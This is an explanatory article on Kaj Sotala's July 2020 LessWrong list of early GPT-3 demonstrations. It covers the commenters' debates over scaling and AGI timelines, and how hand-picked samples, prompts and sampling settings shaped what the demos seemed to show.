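# "Collection of GPT-3 results": Kaj Sotala's 2020 roundup and how its evidence aged

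## GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and what the post collected

*Collection of GPT-3 results* is a short list of links that Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI and psychology, posted on 18 July 2020 to LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in advanced AI. The links lead to early demonstrations of GPT-3, a language model that the AI company OpenAI had announced seven weeks before. Sotala explained in one sentence that he "kept seeing all kinds of crazy reports" of people's experiences with the model, so he had started to collect them. LessWrong's *GPT* index lists the post as a link post to Twitter, with 89 points and 24 comments. Sotala had begun collecting on Twitter by 16 July, when a MetaFilter user, in the thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), pointed to a Twitter thread of GPT-3 examples by @xuenay, Sotala's handle.

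### The model and who could use it

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. It can continue a letter from its opening lines, and it can answer a question because an answer is a likely continuation. The text a user supplies is called the prompt. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and in 2020 people usually measured a model's size by how many parameters it had. The Independent's *GPT-3* reported 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, and 175 billion for GPT-3.

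Before GPT-3, people usually got a language model to do a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands or tens of thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers reported that larger models were much better at performing tasks without fine-tuning. They used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters, and the results sometimes rivalled those of the best fine-tuned systems. For example, if a prompt contains three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the French for the fourth.

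*GPT-3 demos*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed, describes its writer's hobby project of generating fake episode titles and summaries for his favourite podcasts. With GPT-2, he had to retrain the model on the details of every past episode of a show, which took about half an hour on a graphics processor. With GPT-3, he only had to paste in about thirty episodes and type "Title:" to get new ones.

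Few people who read about such feats could try them. OpenAI published the paper at the end of May without releasing the model. On 11 June it opened a waitlist for an API, a service that let programs send text to OpenAI's computers and receive a continuation (announcement reproduced in an AIhub round-up of tweets). Invited users could choose among four models of different sizes but could not fine-tune them. On the day of Sotala's post, the programmer Simon Willison (2020) still described the API as invite-only.

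People could get around the waitlist by playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types any action and a language model writes what happens next. In mid-July its creator, Nick Walton, announced a paid setting called Dragon that ran on a version of GPT-3. A MetaFilter user gave the price as $5. By the end of August, players were paying $10 a month, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020).

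Dragon differed from plain GPT-3. Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), explained in early August that his company had fine-tuned the model on text adventures and that it took in only the last thousand or so tokens of a story (a token is a short chunk of text, often a single word). He added that when a player wrote their own opening, the older GPT-2 generated the first passage after it. The commenters under Sotala's post did not know this in July, and they disagreed about whether the free version of the game ran on GPT-2 or a smaller GPT-3.

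### The entries

After an opening sentence, Sotala's post lists sixteen entries across nineteen lines, three of which only add to the line before. Each entry is a linked description of a line or two, and Sotala quoted none of the outputs.

The first link leads to *GPT-3*, a long page of samples by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and researcher with early access to the API. The samples include poetry, dialogue, jokes, story summaries and passages rewritten in other styles. GPT-3 was too big for Gwern to fine-tune as he had GPT-2, so the results depended on the wording of the prompt. In a MetaFilter thread about the page, a user quoted one of Gwern's prompts, which introduces ten poems by "the latest cutting-edge contemporary poets" and describes them as having remarkable metaphor, rhyme and metre. GPT-3 continued it with a poem in the voice of a dying machine. Praising the poems in the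 prompt helps because a program that predicts text will tend to follow a description of good poems with something that resembles a good poem. LessWrong users had discussed the page in June, in *GPT-3 Fiction Samples*, where one commenter was most impressed that GPT-3 had picked up from the prompt that it should produce Harry Potter parodies in different styles.

Another fiction entry starts from a few lines of dialogue. The prompt briefly mentions that one character is a nineteenth-century noblewoman, and in GPT-3's continuation she refers to the 1800s.

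Four entries concern code. In one, GPT-3 receives a plain request for a page with a table of different nations' GDP and a red button, and returns the code for the page. This looks like the layout generator of Sharif Shameem, a programmer whose demonstrations appeared in nearly every round-up of the time. His program sent the user's description to GPT-3, got back code in JSX (a notation for laying out web pages) and displayed the result. In a tweet reprinted by AIhub, Shameem said that two examples in the prompt had been enough to set the format. He also noted exceptions, including tables, whose code could exceed a 512-token limit.

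His second demonstration on the list went beyond a display-only page to a small working application in React, a widely used toolkit for web interfaces. The programmer swyx (2020), in *gpt3-list*, a catalogue of GPT-3 claims, lists two such applications, a button counter and a to-do list, under working React code. Harley Turan supplied only a bit of React code and the name of a component, such as "HeaderComponent", and GPT-3 wrote the rest. In the fourth entry, GPT-3 translated plain English into shell commands, the terse instructions that programmers type to operate a computer, and translated commands back into English. swyx's catalogue credits this demonstration to the Twitter user harlandduman.

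The Independent was only half right when it remarked that GPT-3 could do this without having been trained to produce code. OpenAI had not set out to build a programming tool, but the archive of web pages that supplied much of the training text contains plenty of code, and small web pages and button counters are among the most common things in it.

Input and output are easiest to compare in the rewriting examples. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, had tweeted a compressed technical thought about GPT-3, and someone used the model to expand the tweet into an essay. Sotala wrote that Bach "mostly endorses" the result. MetaFilter users quoted Bach as saying he was "completely floored" and calling the essay "95% meaningful and 90% correct". He also said that it got the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrong, misdescribed a mathematical function and the way the model extracts solutions, and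 rambled. Overall, he thought it looked like the work of "a reasonably smart redditor". This is probably the best-documented success on the list, because Bach knew what his tweet meant and assessed the essay himself.

Francis Jervis had GPT-3 turn plain English into legal language. In an example printed in Dynamically Typed, the input was "My apartment had mold and it made me sick". In the output, the plaintiff's dwelling "was infested with toxic and allergenic mold spores", and the plaintiff had become physically unable to pursue his or her usual work and recreation. The style is right, but GPT-3 added the claims about toxicity and being unable to work, and somebody would have to prove them if they appeared in a court filing. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether GPT-3 could do the reverse, which "seems much more useful", and another replied with a link to an example from OpenAI.

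Two entries tested GPT-3 on professional questions. Given a brief description of a patient, it produced an explanation that identified asthma, named a drug for it and the type of receptor the drug acts on, and picked the matching answer to a multiple-choice question. The demonstration was probably by Qasim Munye, a medical student at King's College London whom The Independent credited with showing GPT-3 answering medical questions. The case was striking because GPT-3 got a chain of steps right, but medical students rehearse many textbook chains like this one online, so the example cannot show whether GPT-3 worked through the case or recalled a similar one. In an August tweet that AIhub included, the data scientist Rachael Tatman objected to a similar claim about reasoning and asked people not to use language models for medical advice.

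The other professional test was a phone screen, the short technical interview that software companies hold before inviting a candidate in. Kevin Lacker, a computer scientist who had worked at Facebook and Google, gave GPT-3 one, and Sotala wrote that it "comes close to passing". Lacker's interview appears under "Failures" in swyx's catalogue.

For conversation, Sotala linked twice to GPT-3 playing a therapist, "more intense" than ELIZA had ever been. ELIZA, a 1960s program, imitated a therapist largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. The entry in swyx's catalogue points to Nick Cammarata, who also had GPT-3 write a poem about Richard Feynman in the style of Robert Frost. A separate entry has GPT-3 helping with gratitude journaling, which means writing down things one is thankful for. No answer is plainly wrong in therapy or journaling, so these examples are better evidence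 of fluency and tone than of accuracy.

The remaining entries concern AI Dungeon. A Reddit user had shared a game on the Dragon setting in which GPT-3 built a cohesive story around the player's actions, with only a little manual editing. Sotala added AI Dungeon's official announcement, in which Walton showed a sample adventure, admitted that it "may be slightly cherry picked", but said that its coherence was the norm over hundreds of actions. The next line is the list's only first-hand test. Its writer had been "a little skeptical" of some results until he tried Dragon and got a cohesive space opera with almost no editing. The line has no quotation marks or attribution, so it reads as Sotala's own experience.

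In the last and oddest success, a player gives an AI Dungeon character fake wolf ears and then asks her to explain formal logic, and she may use the ears in her example. This requires GPT-3 to carry a detail from the story into an unrelated abstract lesson. Sotala warned that the example came from an anonymous image-board poster and could be fake, and said he had difficulty believing it even after all the other results.

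The setting may have helped. Gwern's later page *NN Inner Monologue* records that GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems when asked for the answer outright, but that same July, users of AI Dungeon and the API discovered they could get it to solve them by having a character work through the steps in dialogue. Gwern's explanation is that writing out the steps makes each one easier, and small gains in accuracy per step compound. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a five-step problem about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve it about 95% of the time.

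Two of the sixteen entries report failures. One says that people could trick GPT-3 into talking nonsense, but also links to a prompt that gets it to point the nonsense out. The other is the closing line, "Of course, even GPT-3 fumbles sometimes." swyx also counted Lacker's interview as a failure, which would make three.

### The comments and the other lists

The most substantial addition in the comments came from the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who posted as TurnTrout. He gave GPT-3 two real essays from the Sequences, the long series by Eliezer Yudkowsky on which LessWrong was founded, and posted the first continuation it produced under the title "The Sequences post you've never read". The essay opens with the question of what a philosopher is, followed by the claim that ordinary language makes it too easy to fool oneself. It then moves on to mathematics and computer programs as languages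 without ambiguity, and to a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, presented as showing that nobody can describe the world perfectly. It ends with the reassurance that one can land on the moon without knowing everything about it.

The essay is a very good imitation, with short sentences, confident turns and homely examples, but its argument is poor. It misstates Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns what certain formal systems can prove about arithmetic, then states it more or less correctly in the next sentence. One reader admitted to having switched back to the window and skimmed the last few paragraphs without noticing anything wrong.

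The sample came with the hypothesis that GPT-3 is limited mainly by its tendency to mirror its training text. By default, according to this hypothesis, it writes no more coherently than an average person, but it will produce smart text if the prompt contains writing by smart people. This fits how language models work and would explain why Gwern's prompts praised their imaginary poets. A single essay could not test the hypothesis, since nobody had generated a matching sample from a mediocre prompt.

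Other commenters added more examples. One described a session that covered how dopamine receptors work, then a poem about Amazon's logistics addressed to the Moon Goddess, and then poems in Chinese written from English instructions. The commenter called the accompanying translations "astonishingly-good". Another used AI Dungeon to question GPT-3 about the future of AI and then about algebra. TurnTrout soon started two threads, one about how far GPT-3 could reason and one, *GPT-3 Gems*, for more samples.

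Several people were keeping lists of GPT-3 results that summer, and the lists differed mostly in how much they covered failures. Dynamically Typed grouped its demonstrations by topic and called them "very impressive, very funny, or both". swyx described the contents of another catalogue as "unverified" and included a section on failures, which covered nonsense answers, memory, and racist or antisemitic output. AIhub devoted much of its round-up to harmful text. Its examples included antisemitic and sexist tweets that Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, had generated with GPT-3 and posted the same day Sotala published his list, which has nothing on bias.

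The lists were also less independent than their number suggests. All of them include Shameem's web pages, and swyx's catalogue links to tweets by @xuenay for its medical example and its fix for nonsense questions.

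## What readers concluded about scaling and AGI timelines

Sotala drew no conclusions in his roundup about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and nobody in the comments offered a timeline for when it would arrive. People argued about timelines elsewhere, under Gwern's fiction samples, under a harsh review of OpenAI's paper, and on their own blogs. They had mostly looked at the same samples and graphs, but some decided that AGI was suddenly much closer, some that GPT-3 was about what they should have expected, and some that it showed little new.

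### The case that AGI had come nearer

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern made the fullest case that larger models trained with more data and computing power will keep gaining general abilities without new fundamental ideas. He dated the essay 28 May 2020 but "considerably expanded" it in July, as he noted in his newsletter *July 2020 News*, and added some passages after that.

Gwern's main evidence was how little OpenAI had changed besides the model's size. GPT-3 was far larger than GPT-2, but its design dated from early 2018 and its training task was the same. Gwern had suspected that the gains from size were already fading in models between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that it might be hard to justify building models beyond 100 billion parameters. But GPT-3's prediction error fell about as far as the trend from much smaller models implied. Nobody had designed GPT-3 to learn from few-shot prompts,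 and he thought GPT-2 had been too small to do so, so he attributed the ability to GPT-3's size.

Gwern thought larger models would be affordable. He put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million and guessed that a model with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million. Even on a pessimistic estimate, a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would cost about a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. He considered that a bargain for human-like performance in many domains. OpenAI had also left known improvements unused, which researchers could try if increasing size stopped helping. GPT-3 learned from text alone, without images or sound, and the way it split text into tokens hurt its arithmetic.

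Gwern explains why a better predictor of text should be more intelligent by looking at the errors that remain as training goes on. He measures them in bits per character, which is roughly how uncertain the model is about the next letter. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5, and learning words brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. After that, the remaining mistakes are rare, and fixing them barely changes the average. For example, always getting "he" and "she" right instead of guessing lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the difference.

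People predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern put the model's gap with human performance at more than 0.4. The gap consists of what the model still gets wrong, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, whether a character is alive or dead, or what each of a dozen schemers at a dinner is plotting. He argued that a program would have to understand such things to close the gap, because it could not predict them otherwise.

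Gwern had never found this convincing by itself. It felt "too much like a magic trick", since a method can work in principle and still need more text than exists, or a model far larger than anyone could build. He took GPT-3 as evidence that the necessary amount of text and model size were achievable.

He then extended the trend. OpenAI's fitted curve gives the prediction error as 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is the computing power used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (one is the computing done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for an error of 1.73. A thousand times more computing power would reduce the error by 28%, to 1.24.

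Gwern compared this with a halving of the error between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he appears to have mixed units. His figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits, while the curve uses natural logarithms, which would put GPT-2 at about 2.3. On that scale, GPT-3 cut the error by about a quarter, so his projected next step was about as large as the last one. Nobody could tell from the curve which abilities would come with that step, and when Gwern raised the question in the essay, he answered that he didn't know.

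Readers of his fiction samples were more willing to discuss timelines. One wrote that their intuitions had just shifted towards short timelines. Another replied "Same" and said they had gone from a 50% chance of human-level AGI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. Neither gave much of an argument for the change.

A commenter who did give one started from an estimate that GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million to train. The commenter argued that Google, Microsoft, Amazon or the US defence department could afford a model 100 times larger, and possibly one 1,000 times larger. At the same price per parameter, those models would cost $460 million and $4.6 billion, or more if they also trained on more text. The commenter expected people to look back on GPT-3 as the "Wright brothers" moment for AGI, but added that OpenAI's own research on scaling had predicted that the trend would start to break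 at about GPT-3's size. Someone dismissed this concern in a reply, citing the unused improvements and arguing that what mattered was whether there was "any way in which [GPT-4] might succeed", not whether there was any way it might fail. That standard is reasonable for guarding against a danger, but estimating a probability also requires counting the ways GPT-4 might fail.

The commenter in the same thread who was most impressed by the Harry Potter parodies was probably Sotala, since the comment follows a request for "more of Kaj's thoughts". The commenter had thought of earlier GPT models as "a very advanced version of a Markov chain" (a Markov chain is a simple program that picks each word based on the few before it). The parodies seemed to require some kind of reasoning. The commenter was not sure that they did, but thought the result was important either way, because if mimicry alone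 could produce the parodies, reasoning was slightly less necessary than it had seemed. The comment gives no timeline.

*Developmental Stages of GPTs*, a LessWrong post from the same summer, went further. Its writer thought that transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, might need no further breakthrough and that "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it".

In 2020, the blogger phylliidadev predicted on Facebook that AGI was one to three years away. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (phylliidadev, 2023) recalls that people kept announcing that GPT-3 could not do something, and then somebody would find a prompt with which it reliably could. Gwern's maxim that one can prove the presence of an ability but not its absence "seemed solid" to the blogger. The maxim is a good warning against dismissing a model too early, but it gives no reason to think that the model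 has abilities nobody has found yet.

The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan moved his timeline less and explained the change at greater length. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. Irpan now gave it a 10% chance by 2035 instead of 2045 and a 50% chance by 2045 instead of 2050, while his 90% date stayed at 2070. He called the particular years a gut feeling. He shortened his timeline partly because he now credited computing power with about 65% of progress towards AGI, up from half.

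Irpan wrote the post in response to GPT-3, but he had revised the dates before people started playing with the model, so the demonstrations cannot have caused the shift, though they were consistent with it. He argued that if performance had held up through a hundredfold increase in size, it would not be too strange if it held up through another. He also noted that OpenAI's scaling laws were projected to start contradicting each other at about a trillion parameters, less than six times GPT-3's size.

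In late August, LessWrong users gathered their AGI forecasts in one thread, where the researcher Ethan Perez estimated the probability of the scaling hypothesis. He gave a 3/4 chance that scaling would produce a language model with human-level ability, a 2/3 chance that researchers could then add vision, and a 1/2 chance that they could get the result to act intelligently in the world. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that scaling and combining existing techniques would be enough, and in that case his median date was 2029. Otherwise, he thought AGI needed several breakthroughs, which could come at any time this century or later. A mixture of the thread's forecasts, weighted by votes, had a median of June 2047, so a ten-year timeline was unusually short even on LessWrong.

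### Impressive, but expected

One commenter in the fiction-samples thread, who already gave AGI perhaps a 20% chance within 20 years, at first felt that the end times might be "right around the corner". On reflection, the feeling seemed mostly unwarranted, because GPT-3 was roughly what the commenter would have expected. If a shorter timeline was now right, they had misjudged GPT-2 the year before. This is good practice, since an event that someone fully expected should not change their estimate, but it is hard to apply honestly because few people had written down what they expected.

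In a LessWrong thread about OpenAI's paper, a commenter scored the predictions they had made about GPT-3 on 21 March 2019. They had predicted that the model would probably arrive in 2020, have between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, and train on about 400 gigabytes of text. These predictions were right or close, with the text dataset coming to 570 gigabytes after filtering. The commenter had wrongly guessed that OpenAI would keep the model secret until 2021 and that the model would handle pictures as well as text.

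The predictions that came true were about the date, the size and the data. The only prediction about ability was that GPT-3 would translate, turn text into pictures and describe pictures in text, at 70% of human performance, and most of that was wrong. So the record is decent evidence that an outsider could foresee a model this large, but only weak evidence that anyone could foresee its abilities. In a reply, someone suggested predicting outcomes next time, such as a model writing articles as well as a person, instead of guessing which project OpenAI would choose.

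The same gap between size and ability came up in late 2021, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on LessWrong. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, along trends that can be extrapolated, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. Christiano said GPT-3 felt "much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's", where "mainline" means the course of events each thought most likely. A commenter backed him with a graph of scores on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. On the graph, GPT-3 was ahead of the trend by only one or two years of ordinary progress.

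Gwern replied that nobody cared about the score, and that it could not be used to predict when a model would become able to learn from examples, write useful programs or break into computers. He challenged the people who followed the trend to name anyone who had said in 2018 that these abilities would appear at the sizes where they did, and the commenter with the graph could not name anyone. Yudkowsky sided with Gwern.

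A commenter who thought progress was gradual cited Google's chatbot Meena, whose answers people rated as more sensible and specific in an almost straight line as its prediction error fell. The commenter also found it a little suspicious that the abilities said to jump were always hard to measure. Both sides could be right, since many separate jumps can average out to a smooth curve. But dating AGI from such a curve also requires knowing how low the error has to go, and neither side could give that number.

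### The case that GPT-3 showed little that was new

The harsh review, "GPT-3: a disappointing paper," came from nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who had used GPT-2 enthusiastically and built a chatbot on it. He wrote it in late May, before OpenAI opened the API, so he was criticizing the evidence in OpenAI's paper, not the samples that Sotala would collect in July.

In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". GPT-2 had been an advance because it showed people what a much larger model could do. Other groups had since built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters, and OpenAI had built a still larger one with much the same design.

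He was not impressed by the test results either. GPT-3 did only fairly well on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks that researchers created because its predecessor was becoming too easy for models. A graph of the SuperGLUE score against the number of worked examples in the prompt showed a rise between no examples and one, after which the line was "pretty flat". If GPT-3 were learning the task as it read, further examples should have kept helping. He had overlooked another graph, in which larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones. In the second half of the review he conceded that this was more impressive, but it did not change his mind.

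His best argument was about arithmetic. OpenAI put 50 solved problems in the prompt before each new one. The largest model got every two-digit addition right and more than 80% of the three-digit ones, while models of up to 6.7 billion parameters got less than 20% right even with two digits. But nostalgebraist pointed out that two different abilities could produce these scores. GPT-3 might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, in which case the examples only indicate which task to do. Or it might be working out the rules from the examples, in which case it could also handle an invented arithmetic where the plus sign meant something else. The second would be a remarkable general ability, but scores on ordinary sums can't show which of the two GPT-3 has.

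He also asked what the fiftieth example could add to the first 49, other than ruling out "trollish" systems that look like addition 98% of the time.

OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply stored the answers. This does not answer the objection, because a model can learn addition during training without storing every sum. The researchers also noticed that GPT-3 often failed to carry the one, and took this as a sign that it was calculating. A LessWrong commenter replied that a model that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake.

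One experiment did impress nostalgebraist. OpenAI told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles". Linguists give children tests like this, and earlier language models had struggled with them. It baffled him that OpenAI reported six successes in six tries and moved on. With so few tries, a model that succeeded only 61% of the time would still get them all right about one time in twenty.

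In the most upvoted reply, Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that GPT-3 continued what GPT-2 had begun and said that was why he was excited. He argued that the GPT-2 paper had implied the same design would become more general as it grew, and that OpenAI had now confirmed it. Another critic, dxu, asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model of this size. Nostalgebraist answered that he would have expected scores to improve in line with the existing trend and fine-tuned models to stay well ahead on most tasks.

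Gwern was ruder, complaining that nostalgebraist had missed graphs by skimming and had singled out a handful of the paper's many tests. He compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the proverbial hostile referee. When nostalgebraist asked what he thought the paper's main significance was, Gwern accused him of bad faith, and another reader objected to the tone. Gwern also answered the question, saying as he had in his essay that the scaling curves had held and that GPT-3 had learned to learn from examples.

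Nostalgebraist said he would have been more impressed by a clear trend towards much better few-shot results in larger models. On many tasks, he saw scores that had mostly levelled off by 175 billion parameters or varied too much to show a trend. A reply listed eight tasks, including arithmetic and unscrambling words, on which small models failed and larger ones suddenly improved, so the flat tasks might also improve suddenly at larger sizes. Nostalgebraist thought this was a fair point, but after looking at the graphs again he decided that the supposed jumps looked like noise. That is hard to maintain for arithmetic, and he had already granted that the ability appeared only in very large models. For the noisier tasks, the graphs were not enough to tell whether the jumps were real.

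He returned to the subject in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), which he drafted in July and published unfinished in November. By then he was arguing with the enthusiasts' whole case, which he set out in four steps:

1. More data and computing power will keep reducing the prediction error, without new ideas.
2. The error could well keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
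3. A model that good would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models become noticeably smarter fast enough along the way for this to matter soon.

He accepted everything except the last step. The argument is urgent if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the computing power, but it has no practical importance if the gain takes 10¹⁰⁰ times as much. Enthusiasts argued that gains came quickly because GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist doubted that it was smarter in any important sense. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older Google model 500 times smaller. He concluded that scaling mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, making them more reliable and easier to bring out. He expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal".

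The comparison with BERT weakens the claim that size gave GPT-3 new abilities on those tests, but it is less relevant to the demonstrations that excited people in July. BERT is usually used to fill in missing words or label text, and fine-tuning it on a benchmark does not enable it to write a page of parody or a small web application. nostalgebraist later admitted that he had not realised OpenAI meant prompting as a practical way to use the model, although he stood by most of his review.

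### Where the readings part

Readers disagreed about whether the samples showed real ability and whether more scale would bring more of it. Nostalgebraist credited even GPT-2 with a real, if noisy, understanding of language, but thought larger models would add little that was new in kind. Christiano expected steady improvement and saw no reason to be startled by a single result that fit the trend. A commenter who cut a timeline from 40 years to 10 because of GPT-3 had to believe that the ability was real and that scale would increase it, and also needed some idea of how fast. Anyone with access to GPT-3 that summer could test what it could already do, but finding out whether scaling would keep bringing gains required larger models.

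## Whether hand-picked samples showed what the model could do

For most of the samples shared in July 2020, nobody had decided beforehand which outputs to keep, so they were not tests. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a LessWrong post, described how casual users could fool themselves. GPT-3 works like autocomplete, so it feels natural to undo a dull reply or trim a long one. Its word choice is partly random by default, so a user can ask again until it gives a good answer. People then share the interesting transcripts and forget the boring ones, and readers pass on the best of what they see.

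Hand-picking can have a large effect even if everyone is honest. If a model gets a certain kind of question right 30% of the time, a user who tries five times will have a correct answer to show about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Stating the success rate only partly helps because, as a commenter noted, reading "30%" is not the same as reading all the stupid answers.

Hand-picking samples does less harm if the person choosing them counts how many they read. In *GPT-3*, Gwern judged progress by how many poems he had to read to find one worth showing. The number was 50 to 100 with the largest GPT-2, and about five, perhaps as few as three, with GPT-3 once he had a good prompt. These counts are more informative than any single poem, though they depend on one person's taste and leave out the work of finding the prompt. Sotala's list has no such count for any entry.

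### An algebra lesson in AI Dungeon

One commenter under Sotala's post had been questioning GPT-3 through AI Dungeon and posted part of an algebra lesson. The player gave three worked examples, all correct, and then set some problems:

| Problem | Answer in the game | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| x + 2 = 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2x + 6 = 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 101 + 10x = 121 | 10 | 2 |
| x² + x = 110 | 10 | 10 (or −11) |
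| Square root of 120 | 10.71… | 10.95… |

The game got two right and three wrong. For 2x + 6 = 10 it answered 4, the result of subtracting 6 from 10 without then dividing by 2. It correctly answered 10 for x² + x = 110, which looks harder, but its previous answer had also been 10, so it may just have repeated that.

The player admitted to pressing the game's "redo" button after wrong or incoherent answers. Correct answers didn't need redoing, so the model got at most two of the five right at the first attempt. The player had used the same method in an earlier conversation about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually. A reader called that conversation "remarkably coherent", but some of the coherence came from the player discarding evasive and nonsensical replies.

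It is also unclear which model did the algebra. A reader asked whether the player had paid for the Dragon setting, which started the disagreement about whether the free game used GPT-2 or a smaller GPT-3. The argument for GPT-2 was that Walton's announcement mentioned GPT-3 only for paying users. The argument for a smaller GPT-3 was based on a tweet by Walton. A commenter who had tried the smaller versions through the API found them "mostly a waste of time".

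Even paying users had to turn on Dragon in the settings. A commenter in the replication thread said some players picked the wrong option and still called the result GPT-3. Gwern eventually advised against treating even Dragon as GPT-3, because fine-tuning seemed to have damaged it. So a wrong answer from the game was weak evidence about what GPT-3 could do.

### Failures that came from the prompt

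Another commenter in the replication thread thought bad prompts and settings were a bigger problem than picking the best samples. Selection might make a one-in-a-hundred success look typical, but a bad prompt could make a near-certain success almost impossible. Critics also liked to share bad samples, and one set had spread widely.

Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020) used OpenAI's standard question-answering prompt, five factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 did well on trivia and on most common-sense questions, but it answered nonsense questions just as readily. It answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

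Every question in the prompt gets a confident answer, so the most likely continuation is another confident answer. Lacker himself pointed out that the prompt had no examples of nonsense. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, wrote the fix that Sotala had linked to, a prompt describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. The prompt included two examples of nonsense questions, and GPT-3 then began to call such questions out.

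Arram Sabeti, a blogger with access to the API, wondered whether Cammarata had been lucky. In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, he tried a longer version of the prompt on 51 questions. GPT-3 caught 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones.

These scores slightly overstate GPT-3's ability. At first GPT-3 dismissed "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and counted the improved answer. He also reworded some of the nonsense examples into eight sensible questions. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", but he left all eight out of the total. GPT-3 was partly reacting to how closely a question resembled the examples.

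The prompt still had this weakness when the argument resumed in 2022. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, GPT-3 dismissed a question about US president Warren Harding's great-grandparents. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, ran a small test that added "I don't know" as a third option. GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance but was "certainly not reliable". Lacker was right about what people would get from the standard prompt, but GPT-3 could do better, as his critics said.

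The sampling settings, which control how GPT-3 chooses its words, also mattered, especially temperature. At 0, GPT-3 always takes the most likely next token, and at higher values it more often takes a less likely one. When Sabeti put the bonks question to GPT-3 with Cammarata's prompt, "yo" had a 36% chance of being the first token, and the next most likely token had 17.5%. GPT-3 would therefore call the question nonsense every time at temperature 0 but only about one time in three at temperature 1, a difference that a screenshot doesn't show.

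Two other settings were top-p, which cuts off the least likely tokens, and best-of, which makes GPT-3 write several complete answers and keeps the one with the highest overall probability. Best-of is fairer than having a player press "redo", because the selection doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. But a commenter in the replication thread observed that people who use it are testing a different algorithm from people who don't.

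The argument over the "fumbles" in the last line of Sotala's post involved GPT-3's settings. That line linked to *All your questions answered* by Janelle Shane, who writes about AI's odder behaviour. She asked GPT-3 ten times how many legs a horse has. Two answers were correct, one was wrong, and seven were technically correct but strange, such as "Four. You don't count the horse's nose as a leg." GPT-3 was right only once in ten tries about how many eyes a horse has. Shane then turned the creativity setting down until the answer stopped changing, and GPT-3 kept answering that horses have four eyes, "Two in front, two in back."

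A commenter under Sotala's post thought GPT-3 had treated the questions as the openings of jokes, and quoted a tweet by Gwern, who had got much more sensible answers with a plainer prompt, a temperature above 0.9, a top-p of 0.98 and a best-of above 10. The explanation is plausible because Shane's prompt contained only the question, and people who ask in writing how many legs a horse has are often joking. Lowering the temperature would not help if a joke was the most likely continuation. But Gwern had changed both the prompt and the settings, so we can't tell from his result which had caused the less sensible answers.

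Shane reported how often she had asked, which few of the people on Sotala's list did. But she also said, in a tweet that AIhub reprinted, that she filtered out "the problematic stuff" before posting. If others did the same, the shared samples also understated how often GPT-3 wrote something offensive.

### Whether a failure can prove anything

Sabeti also ran an experiment with almost no selection, in a post on fiction prompts. He used the same invented title and author each time and changed only the line above them. One version introduced "an award winning short story" and another a story from fanfiction.net. He printed the first five stories for each of four versions, leaving out the 4 of 24 tries in which GPT-3 wrote something other than a story.

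In one "award winning" story, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In a fanfiction.net story, children run home to tell their parents what they have found, and the parents call scientists. Sabeti also found more spelling and grammar mistakes in the fanfiction.net stories. Turner's imitation of the Sequences lacked this comparison, which supports his idea that GPT-3 writes about as well as the prompt leads it to. The evidence would be stronger if the stories had been judged by someone who didn't know which prompt each came from, since Sabeti knew and had predicted how they would rank.

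Sabeti concluded that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". Taken strictly, this means no one could ever show that GPT-3 can't do a task, because some untried prompt might still work.

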